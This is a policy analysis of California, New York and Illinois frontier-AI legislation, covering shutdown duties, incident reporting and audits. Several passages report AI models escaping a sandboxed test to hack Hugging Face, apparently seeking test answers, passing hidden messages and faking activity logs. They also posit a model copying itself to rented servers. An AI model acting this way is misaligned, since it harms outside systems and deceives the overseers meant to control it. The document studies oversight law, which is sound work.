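Early versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive developers' certifications and issue safety guidance. The division would also have described which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It would have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an emergency. In August, Wiener removed the division and gave its main remaining tasks to an existing agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Those tasks did not include the emergency guidance, so no office would have had to plan how to use the governor's emergency powers, which would have stayed the same, on an AI system.

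By mid-April the bill also required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. An officer who knowingly lied about having a shutdown capability could have faced criminal charges. Brookings explains that perjury requires a knowingly false statement and that prosecutors rarely charge it, so the startup accelerator Y Combinator was wrong to promote the broader claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. In August Wiener probably weakened the shutdown duty only slightly when he replaced the perjury certification with a signed statement of compliance, which was subject to existing law on false documents.

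Wiener told KQED that he had made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state faced a large budget deficit. Removing the new division would reduce the bill's cost. Brookings reports that Anthropic had requested the limit on enforcement before harm. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals. He also told KQED, "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak." The removal of most fines before harm is hard to reconcile with that statement, but his decision to keep the shutdown duty supports it.

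### Can a developer switch off an open model?

The main objection to the shutdown clause concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. The developer has no practical way to shut down other people's copies. If the law required developers to be able to shut down every copy, none could lawfully release an open model large enough to be covered.

Critics and supporters repeated this argument throughout 2024 while the clause kept changing, so whether a given statement was right depends on its date.

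| Statement | Text it addressed | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance: developers would have to halt "all derivative models" | Apparently a version before June 5 | Plausible, because "a person" was unclear |
| California Chamber of Commerce: the new exclusions are hard to interpret | June 5 | Fair |
| Assembly committee: developers need a switch only for models "they themselves control" | June 20 | Probably right, but the wording left some doubt |
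| Fei-Fei Li: the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI | June 20 | Weak, though it had some basis in the text |
| The same objection after the final amendments | Enrolled | Wrong about the shutdown duty |

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and developers that supports open AI, made its argument in an open letter. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* quoted the letter in August, but the letter refers to models of "similar performance", a test that Wiener had deleted on June 5. The group was evidently writing about an older version of the bill, and its concern about that version was reasonable. Brookings says the earlier versions had "unambiguously required developer control", which seems too strong because the definition referred only to "a person".

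The June 5 version tried to solve the problem by excluding models that people obtained under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This describes a typical open-source license, which anyone may accept. It might also describe the standard terms of a commercial chatbot. If so, the exclusion could have covered the models that developers can most easily switch off. The Chamber was right that the wording was difficult, but it could have helped the Chamber's members as well as hurt them.

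The committee replaced the definition with a simpler one. In its analysis, it explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The new definition limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but did not apply that limit to "a covered model". The unqualified phrase is better read as excluding downloaded copies, because the same draft classified an unmodified copy as a derivative, and the developer had to be able to stop only the derivatives it controlled. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published her criticism after the committee made this change.

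The final amendments applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August text, states that copies other people use after a release are not under the developer's control, so the shutdown requirement does not apply to them.

Critics of open models could now make the opposite complaint, as thezvi already had in June, arguing that open models "cannot comply with the actual safety need" behind a shutdown duty and had simply received an exception. Likewise, if someone stole a model's weights and ran them abroad, the developer would no longer control that copy and would have no duty to be able to shut it down. The bill tried to prevent these situations by requiring security against theft and forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

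Open developers still had a serious argument against the rule on release. According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that releasing a dangerous one was careless. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and investor, told KQED that fear of lawsuits would discourage large companies from sharing their software. Narrowing the shutdown clause could not have addressed that objection, because it concerns liability.

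In August, Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* originally reported that the amendments had removed the kill-switch requirement, the opposite error from the one in the reports about Montana. The outlet later corrected the story and confirmed that the requirement was still in the bill, but did not explain the mistake. The reporter may have confused the requirement with the court-ordered shutdown, which Wiener had just removed by name. Readers could not have checked this from the bill's enacting title, which described the bill only as "relating to artificial intelligence".

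### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 and the Senate approved the final version the next day. Eight Democrats in California's congressional delegation had already written to Newsom that they would support a veto, according to Pluribus News. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarized Newsom's concern as being about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous, and warned that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions, and he wanted regulation to rest on more evidence about what AI systems can do.

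In his veto message, Newsom did not mention shutdown, a kill switch or open models. He described the bill's requirements only in general terms, as safeguards and policies to prevent catastrophic harm, and agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message therefore contains no direct evidence that he opposed the shutdown duty.

Wiener's amendments had increased the reliance on cost that Newsom criticized. He had added the $100 million test in June and removed the test for similar abilities, and both changes helped to reassure smaller companies. Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings would support a shutdown duty based on where an AI system is used. Montana's SB 212, introduced four months later, began with such a duty.

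### The 2025 report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. The group, led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report sets out principles for lawmakers and does not endorse or oppose any bill. It favors greater transparency, whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events, but it does not recommend requiring a shutdown capability.

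Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took a similar approach. Its first version, from early 2025, consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. He added safety and transparency requirements in July, after the experts published their report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|
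| Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No equivalent |
| The safety protocol must describe when the developer would do so | The safety framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents |
| Cluster operators must be able to shut down customers' computing | No equivalent |
| Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent |

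A developer can still promise a shutdown capability in its framework, and it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise while it remains there. But the promise is voluntary, and the developer may later remove it by revising the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The texts show that the duty disappeared between the two bills but not why, so any explanation is an inference. The omission was probably not an oversight, because Wiener wrote both bills and California Assembly members could read in a later committee analysis that SB 1047 would have required "shutdown capabilities".

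Pressure from supporters of open models may explain why the next law left out the shutdown duty. Li had attacked the kill switch in 2024 and then helped lead the expert group, but she was one of three leaders. The group's report does not mention the idea, which does not show that she or anyone else rejected it. Wiener had also already answered the objection by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled, so the objection gave him no obvious reason to drop it.

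Another possible explanation for the shutdown clause's omission is industry lobbying in general. Trade associations opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and the Chamber specifically criticized the clause. But that opposition does not show that anyone asked Wiener to leave the clause out in 2025, or that he did so in response.

The most likely explanation for the omission is that Wiener wanted a bill Newsom would sign, so he built SB 53 around the recommendations of Newsom's own experts. The timing of the July amendments fits this, as does Wiener's 2024 remark to KQED about changing SB 1047 to improve its chances with the governor. SB 53 also omitted the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the rules for cluster operators, which suggests that the shutdown duty was dropped as part of a general move from safety mandates to disclosure. But that move does not fully explain why this duty was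 dropped. A shutdown duty limited to a developer's own copies would have been one of the easier mandates to keep, and neither the veto message nor the experts' report gives a reason for dropping it.

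## Incident reporting: what must be reported, by whom and how fast

Wiener left the shutdown duty out of SB 53 but kept a duty to report dangerous incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also includes a reporting duty, both as the legislature passed it in June 2025 and as revised after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The three texts differ on what triggers a report, how long the company has to file it, which office receives it and how large the fine can be. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require the company to report the break-in.

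### Why the clause survives

A reporting duty requires little of a company until something goes wrong, and it does not set rules for how the company builds or runs a model. It also suits officials who, like Newsom in 2024, want more evidence before they regulate further. Companies accept the idea in principle. John Lindsay of OpenAI told California lawmakers in August 2026 that the company supports requiring developers to report serious safety incidents, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

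Lawmakers can also answer an objection by adjusting one part of a clause instead of deleting it, as they did several times with SB 53 in the summer of 2025. In July, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers would have had to report incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, and the bill counted a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September, according to another Assembly analysis, reports went to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and developers had 24 hours to report an imminent threat. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.

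Some of these edits made the law stricter for industry, including the 24-hour reporting rule and the lower casualty figure, which the enacted law set at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

SB 833, a 2025 California bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure run by state agencies, lost its incident reporting system. According to a California Assembly analysis, the removal appears to have addressed the main concern of the bill's industry opponents.

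### Four versions of the duty

SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident", according to the digest on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text of SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and Counsel Stack has the codified reporting section.

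| | SB 1047, enrolled (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm | Mostly actual death, injury or catastrophe; also some deception by a model | Critical harm, or an event that demonstrably raises the risk of it | Closely follows SB 53 |
| Start of the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | "Discovering" the incident | Same as SB 1047 | Determining that an incident occurred, as Hochul's office described it |
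| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney general | Cal OES; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Mostly general public-records law | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share reports with other authorities | Mostly general public-records law | Follows California's model |
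| Maximum penalty | A share of computing cost, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act had nearly the same trigger for incident reporting. Under both, four kinds of event could count as incidents: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, and unauthorized use of the model.

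New York's amended RAISE Act keeps its 72-hour reporting deadline but largely adopts California's definition of a reportable incident. California gives companies 15 days to report much the same small set of events, so comparing only the deadlines overstates how much stricter New York's law is.

SB 53 requires every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report incidents. But it sets fines only for "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under the act.

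The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already meet the definition of a "critical safety incident" and pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Three of the four parts of that definition require harm to have happened, so the authorities would seldom get a warning under this rule before the first person is hurt. The rule could still help them prevent further injuries.

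When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as how long it is. "Discovering" an incident could mean noticing something odd or finishing an investigation, and a company's lawyers would prefer the second reading. SB 1047's reasonable-belief test left less room for this argument, because the reporting period could start while the developer was still working out the cause.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

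SB 53's definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
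- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last of these can apply before any harm occurs. It is also the only one that excludes evaluations, so an injury caused by a loss of control would count even if it happened during a test.

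SB 53's harm conditions can exclude a serious loss of control from reporting while covering a smaller one. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, copies itself to rented servers and runs there for a weekend before engineers delete the copies. If nobody is hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, SB 53 requires no report, and shortening the 15-day deadline would not change that. If the model had instead interfered with an elevator and a passenger had broken an arm, the developer would have to report it. A loss of control that caused $900 million in damage but no injuries would still fall below the catastrophe threshold.

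SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the weekend escape within 72 hours. The developer could have argued that the escape did not demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, but that would have been hard to defend when the model could copy itself onto other people's servers.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Lindsay told lawmakers that the phrase has technical and legal meanings, and that OpenAI considers factors such as whether a model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether people could contain it. Under this approach, a model that breaks into another company to pass a test might not count as a loss of control, because it was still pursuing the objective it was given.

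The act's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that only damages property. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft. It has little practical effect, since that definition mainly helps decide which employees the chapter protects.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a "critical safety incident". Changing any of these definitions would take a new law.

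### The Hugging Face incident under each law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were apparently looking for the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI publicly linked the attack to its models several days later.

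Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three parts of the definition. No death or injury was reported, which rules out the parts on stolen weights and loss of control, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The deception part is much closer to being met. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the models, working as a swarm of agents, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a deceptive technique, and it plausibly subverts the developer's monitoring.

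The law's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion probably does not apply unless OpenAI had also set out to see whether the models would tamper with their logs.

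The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that a group of models that escapes, hides what it did and attacks a stranger demonstrates such a risk. OpenAI could reply that the test involved an unreleased prototype running without its normal safeguards, which shows little about the danger from models the public can use. The definition of catastrophic risk weakens this reply, because it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a risk that arises during testing counts. A court could reasonably decide either way.

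METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified, so Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs when it reached its view. If the faked logs did make the incident reportable, the 15-day deadline would run from when OpenAI discovered the incident, and the parties could dispute whether that meant discovering the break-in or the deception. When Mission Local asked about the narrow trigger in September, a Cal OES spokesperson said the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

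SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident, because the models had acted in ways nobody asked for and the controls meant to contain them had failed. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his vetoed bill would have covered the incident because it had several separate triggers. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, but the harm itself did not have to occur. Once OpenAI had good reason to believe that its own models were responsible, it would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. If it had made that connection on a Monday, the report would have been due that Thursday, while a 15-day deadline would have run until the Tuesday two weeks later.

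The RAISE Act as passed would probably have given the same result as SB 1047, with reports going to two New York offices. The amended act would raise the same questions as SB 53, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it imposed no duty in July.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in within days, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have alerted the state little sooner. A requirement to also report events that increased the risk of critical harm, as in SB 1047, might have alerted it weeks earlier. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, and Snow testified that the company had detected similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. If those events showed an increased risk of critical harm, SB 1047 would have required a report before the models reached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether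 they did, or whether the attorney general's office would have known what to do with such a report.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases where its models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Its representative, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that a test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake and that the models had not broken out of it. One of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but does not require it, so Anthropic might not have had to report that case even if someone had been hurt.

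### Reports under SB 53 so far

The public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported since the law took effect in January 2026. Cal OES's reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents, but gave no number. He acknowledged that the state had learned of those incidents through voluntary public disclosure, which Bauer-Kahan thought was probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce.

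The first official figures may come from a report that SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the governor and Legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date. The report must contain only anonymized and aggregated information. With so few frontier developers, Cal OES might find it hard to describe a single incident without identifying the developer, and may therefore disclose very little.

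The individual reports are likely to stay secret. CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and the versions shared with lawmakers may omit what companies call trade secrets.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could in principle reveal a problem before it becomes an incident. But they cover only the assessments a developer has made, so they need not include a warning sign that nobody assessed.

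Other documents that SB 53 requires are public, so outsiders can check them. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outside group could not make the same complaint about incident reports, because it has no way to know whether a company has filed one.

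Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Snow also told the hearing that the state had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations but, seven months after the law took effect, was still preparing procedures for responding to extreme incidents.

### Are narrow triggers and long deadlines justified?

One argument for a narrow reporting trigger is that a broad one would produce too many false alarms. Developers constantly test models for dangerous behavior, and many odd results are insignificant. If developers reported every one, Cal OES might overlook one that mattered. The Cal OES spokesperson reasonably said that SB 53 should not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

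Anthropic's review suggests that lawmakers could require reports of some named serious events, even when no one has been injured, and still keep the number of reports manageable. A rule covering unauthorized access to outsiders' systems would have produced three cases from about 141,000 logs. Those logs came from one company and one type of test, so they are not enough to estimate how many reports a vaguer phrase such as "failure of controls" would produce.

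A narrow trigger also leaves more to the judgment of the developer, which decides first whether an event qualifies. If it decides against reporting, the state may never learn that there was a question. Members of the public can use the portal too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but Cal OES has to review developers' reports and may ignore others. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they tell the attorney general about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the reporting rule. That protection helps little when the event was never reportable and poses no specific and substantial danger.

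The argument for longer deadlines is that a company knows little in the first few days. Hugging Face had stopped the July intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Lindsay said investigators then had to go through billions of agent actions, and on August 10 he still could not say whether the event was legally a loss of control. A report written within 72 hours might have been wrong, including about which system was responsible.

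But OpenAI still lacked a full account after more than 15 days, so waiting for complete facts would mean a deadline of months. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by requiring only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A company could usually write that in an afternoon. If it learns more afterward, it "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to correct even a badly wrong first report, which is a weakness. A short first deadline with a mandatory follow-up would address both concerns. Lawmakers could also set different deadlines for different harms, as the European Union does.

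The need for secrecy is a stronger objection. An incident report might describe an unfixed software flaw or how a model got past its safeguards, and either would help attackers. It might also reveal trade secrets. SB 53's findings give the risk to public safety as a reason to keep reports out of public records. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets when they share a report with other authorities.

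Confidentiality answers most of the objection to telling the state, but it can also keep other developers from learning about an incident. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had published what happened. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California, Anthropic might not have known to look. SB 53 allows officials to send reports to other government bodies, but does not expressly provide for warning other developers. The state could presumably issue a general warning without identifying the company, but the act does not require it to.

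A reporting duty could also discourage companies from investigating, since a developer that never looks closely may never "discover" an incident. SB 1047's reasonable-belief test would have reduced this incentive, but only for a developer that already knew of suspicious facts.

### Proposals to widen the definition

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by amending it to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had earlier opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

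On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise him on several changes to AI law. One was to update the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. This suggests he did not think the existing definition clearly covered them.

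*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argued on November 10 that California must ensure developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the governor's office announced the agency's recommendation to expand incident reporting and add other requirements (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the Legislature would have to pass a bill to change SB 53.

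The simplest amendment would delete "causing death or bodily injury" from the part on loss of control. That would probably make an event like the Hugging Face attack reportable, but companies could still dispute what "loss of control" means. Lawmakers could instead list the events that must be reported, such as a model leaving its test environment or entering an outsider's systems without permission. A list would be easier to apply, but it could omit incidents nobody anticipated.

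## Audits: required, postponed and dropped

One reason to require outside audits is that a state cannot act on an incident a company never reports. Between 2024 and 2026, four state bills on frontier models proposed mandatory yearly third-party audits. California's SB 1047 still had its audit clause when Newsom vetoed it, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lost theirs before passage. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls it "a significant step further" than the California and New York laws.

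### What an audit clause needs

A developer might promise in its published safety framework to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to have a senior manager review the results before release. An auditor would check whether the developer did both.

The auditor needs the test logs, the record of the manager's review, and perhaps access to the model. If the company decides what to hand over, the auditor can confirm only that those documents are consistent with one another.

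The auditor also needs a standard to measure the company against. A company that promised very little will easily pass an audit against its own framework, but if a statute sets the duties, the auditor can report a breach whatever the company promised. Auditors need rules for their own work too, such as how many tests to sample and what counts as proof that a review took place. Without them, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

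In all four bills the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which makes it hard for the auditor to be independent. A clause can forbid financial ties and fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

Someone outside the company also has to read the report and be able to act on it, since a report that stays with the developer is only private advice. Skipping the audit is the cheapest option for a developer unless the law penalizes doing so.

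### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The August 2024 amendments weakened SB 1047's fines but strengthened its audit clause. Under the earlier text, the Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance that auditors could ignore. According to Calvin, the amended bill required an existing state agency to write binding rules for auditors and let the attorney general seek penalties against an auditor who knowingly made a material misstatement. Calvin also expected the audits to discourage companies from redacting too much of what they published. But developers could be fined only if there was harm or an imminent threat, so one that never hired an auditor would probably have faced only a court order to hire one.

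SB 53 had no audit duty until July 2025, when an Assembly committee added one. Large developers would have undergone a yearly audit starting in 2030. The duty was lighter than SB 1047's because the auditor would have checked each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols. The delay was meant to let the "nascent industry of AI auditors" grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The auditors would have had access to any materials they reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results, according to the committee's analysis of another bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

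By early September 2025, the bill no longer included the audit requirement. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The analysis does not identify who objected to the audits specifically. Two business groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener amended it. The audit requirement may also have been easy to give up because it would not have taken effect until 2030.

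The enacted law replaces the audit with disclosure. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The July amendments would also have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. That requirement, a much weaker form of SB 1047's shutdown duty, is also missing from the September version.

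Two other California bills, SB 243 on companion chatbots and SB 503 on bias in health care AI, lost their requirements for independent audits in the same period. According to the Assembly committee, California had seen "numerous attempts" to require AI audits as of July 2026 but had enacted no such requirement.

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. As introduced in March 2025, the bill would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed it that June without the requirement, and the later rewrite did not restore it.

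### Illinois

The Illinois law began as Senate Bill 315 and is now Public Act 104-0538, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A separate Senate bill, SB 3312, has the same short title. The legislature's page for SB 3312, *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), shows that it went back to a committee the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

The other labels on SB 315 barely describe its contents. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives its title as "BUSINESS-TECH", and the enacting title is "An Act concerning business". Senator Don Harmon filed the bill in January 2025, apparently as a placeholder, and it lay idle until Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment with the AI text on May 11, 2026. An earlier House bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, already included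 an audit duty. Didech became SB 315's sponsor in the House.

At a hearing on May 13, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop a "next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Six days later Edly-Allen filed a second amendment, which rewrote the audit clause. The changes were requested or recommended by the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation. Schweikert does not report who asked for which change.

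The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's first AI text with the enacted law. The law's audit clause has the same wording as the one in the second amendment.

| | First AI text, May 11 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| How to audit | "best practices" | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Who may audit | A "third party" | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety |
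| Independence | The word "independent" | No financial interest in either direction; no fee that depends on the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | "all materials reasonably necessary", under security limits the developer may set |
| Breaches in the report | Any the auditor identifies | "material deviations", with an explanation of each |
| Public version | Redacted report | Redacted report and a summary, within 30 days |
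| Copy the state may request | Complete, except where federal law requires redactions | The developer may also redact trade secrets, security matters and more |
| Fine for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same |

The second amendment addressed Curran's complaint and made the auditor more independent. It also postponed the audits by a year and let auditors leave out small breaches. Leaving those out seems reasonable if the report is to be readable.

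The change to the state's copy is more serious. Suppose an auditor finds that a company protects its model weights far less well than it promised in its framework. The company could redact the finding as a cybersecurity matter, arguing that publishing the details would help thieves. Under the first text, the attorney general could still have asked for the full finding. Under the enacted law, the company may redact the state's copy on the same grounds as the public one. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only as far as its security concerns allow. The attorney general, the only official who can sue for these penalties, might learn little except that the company had removed something.

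The state could presumably obtain the full report through an investigation or a lawsuit. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected the state to obtain some.

The audit in the Illinois act checks only compliance with section 10, which covers the safety framework, the reports published with each model and similar duties. Section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so an auditor can report broken promises. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so an auditor need not check whether the developer has failed to report one. Yet a developer may follow a federal scheme instead of the state act only if that scheme includes audits of incident reporting. The act contains no shutdown duty, so an auditor will look for a shutdown capability only if the developer has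 promised one.

Unlike SB 1047, the act lets the state fine a developer for skipping the audit even if nobody has suffered harm. The fine is small for the companies concerned. The duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. SB 1047 would have penalized auditors who wrote false reports, but the act sets no such penalty.

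The audit clause stayed in the bill when the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and when the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The framework and audit requirements both start on January 1, 2028, so the first audit reports will probably not appear until well into that year.

### California's official auditors

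California has taken the opposite approach, creating official auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two linked bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became Chapter 179 of that year's laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It has the state certify independent verification organizations with enough technical expertise to review AI systems for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became Chapter 178, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

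Neither law requires a developer to use these bodies. Nine days after signing the laws, the Governor of California ordered a state agency to advise him on requiring large frontier developers to do so.

As introduced in February 2025, SB 813 would have had California's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). These organizations would have written safety standards and certified AI models that met them. Developers would have had a strong reason to volunteer for certification, because it carried a legal presumption that could have protected them from liability, as LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) explains.

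By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state standards commission, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The text before the Assembly committee in July had two levels of standard. An ordinary auditor would check whether a system met the requirements of California law, and an independent verification organization could judge whether it went substantially beyond them. If someone later sued over harm from an audited system, the audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer could present a good report but the court would weigh it with the other evidence.

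The enacted bill probably omits the commission too. Its heading mentions only the verification organizations, while earlier headings named the commission first, and the governor's order assigns the work to the Government Operations Agency.

AB 1405's audit standards similarly do little until another statute requires an audit. The bill's 2025 version set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under state statutes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that the bill's program, which would let the public report misconduct by auditors, would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

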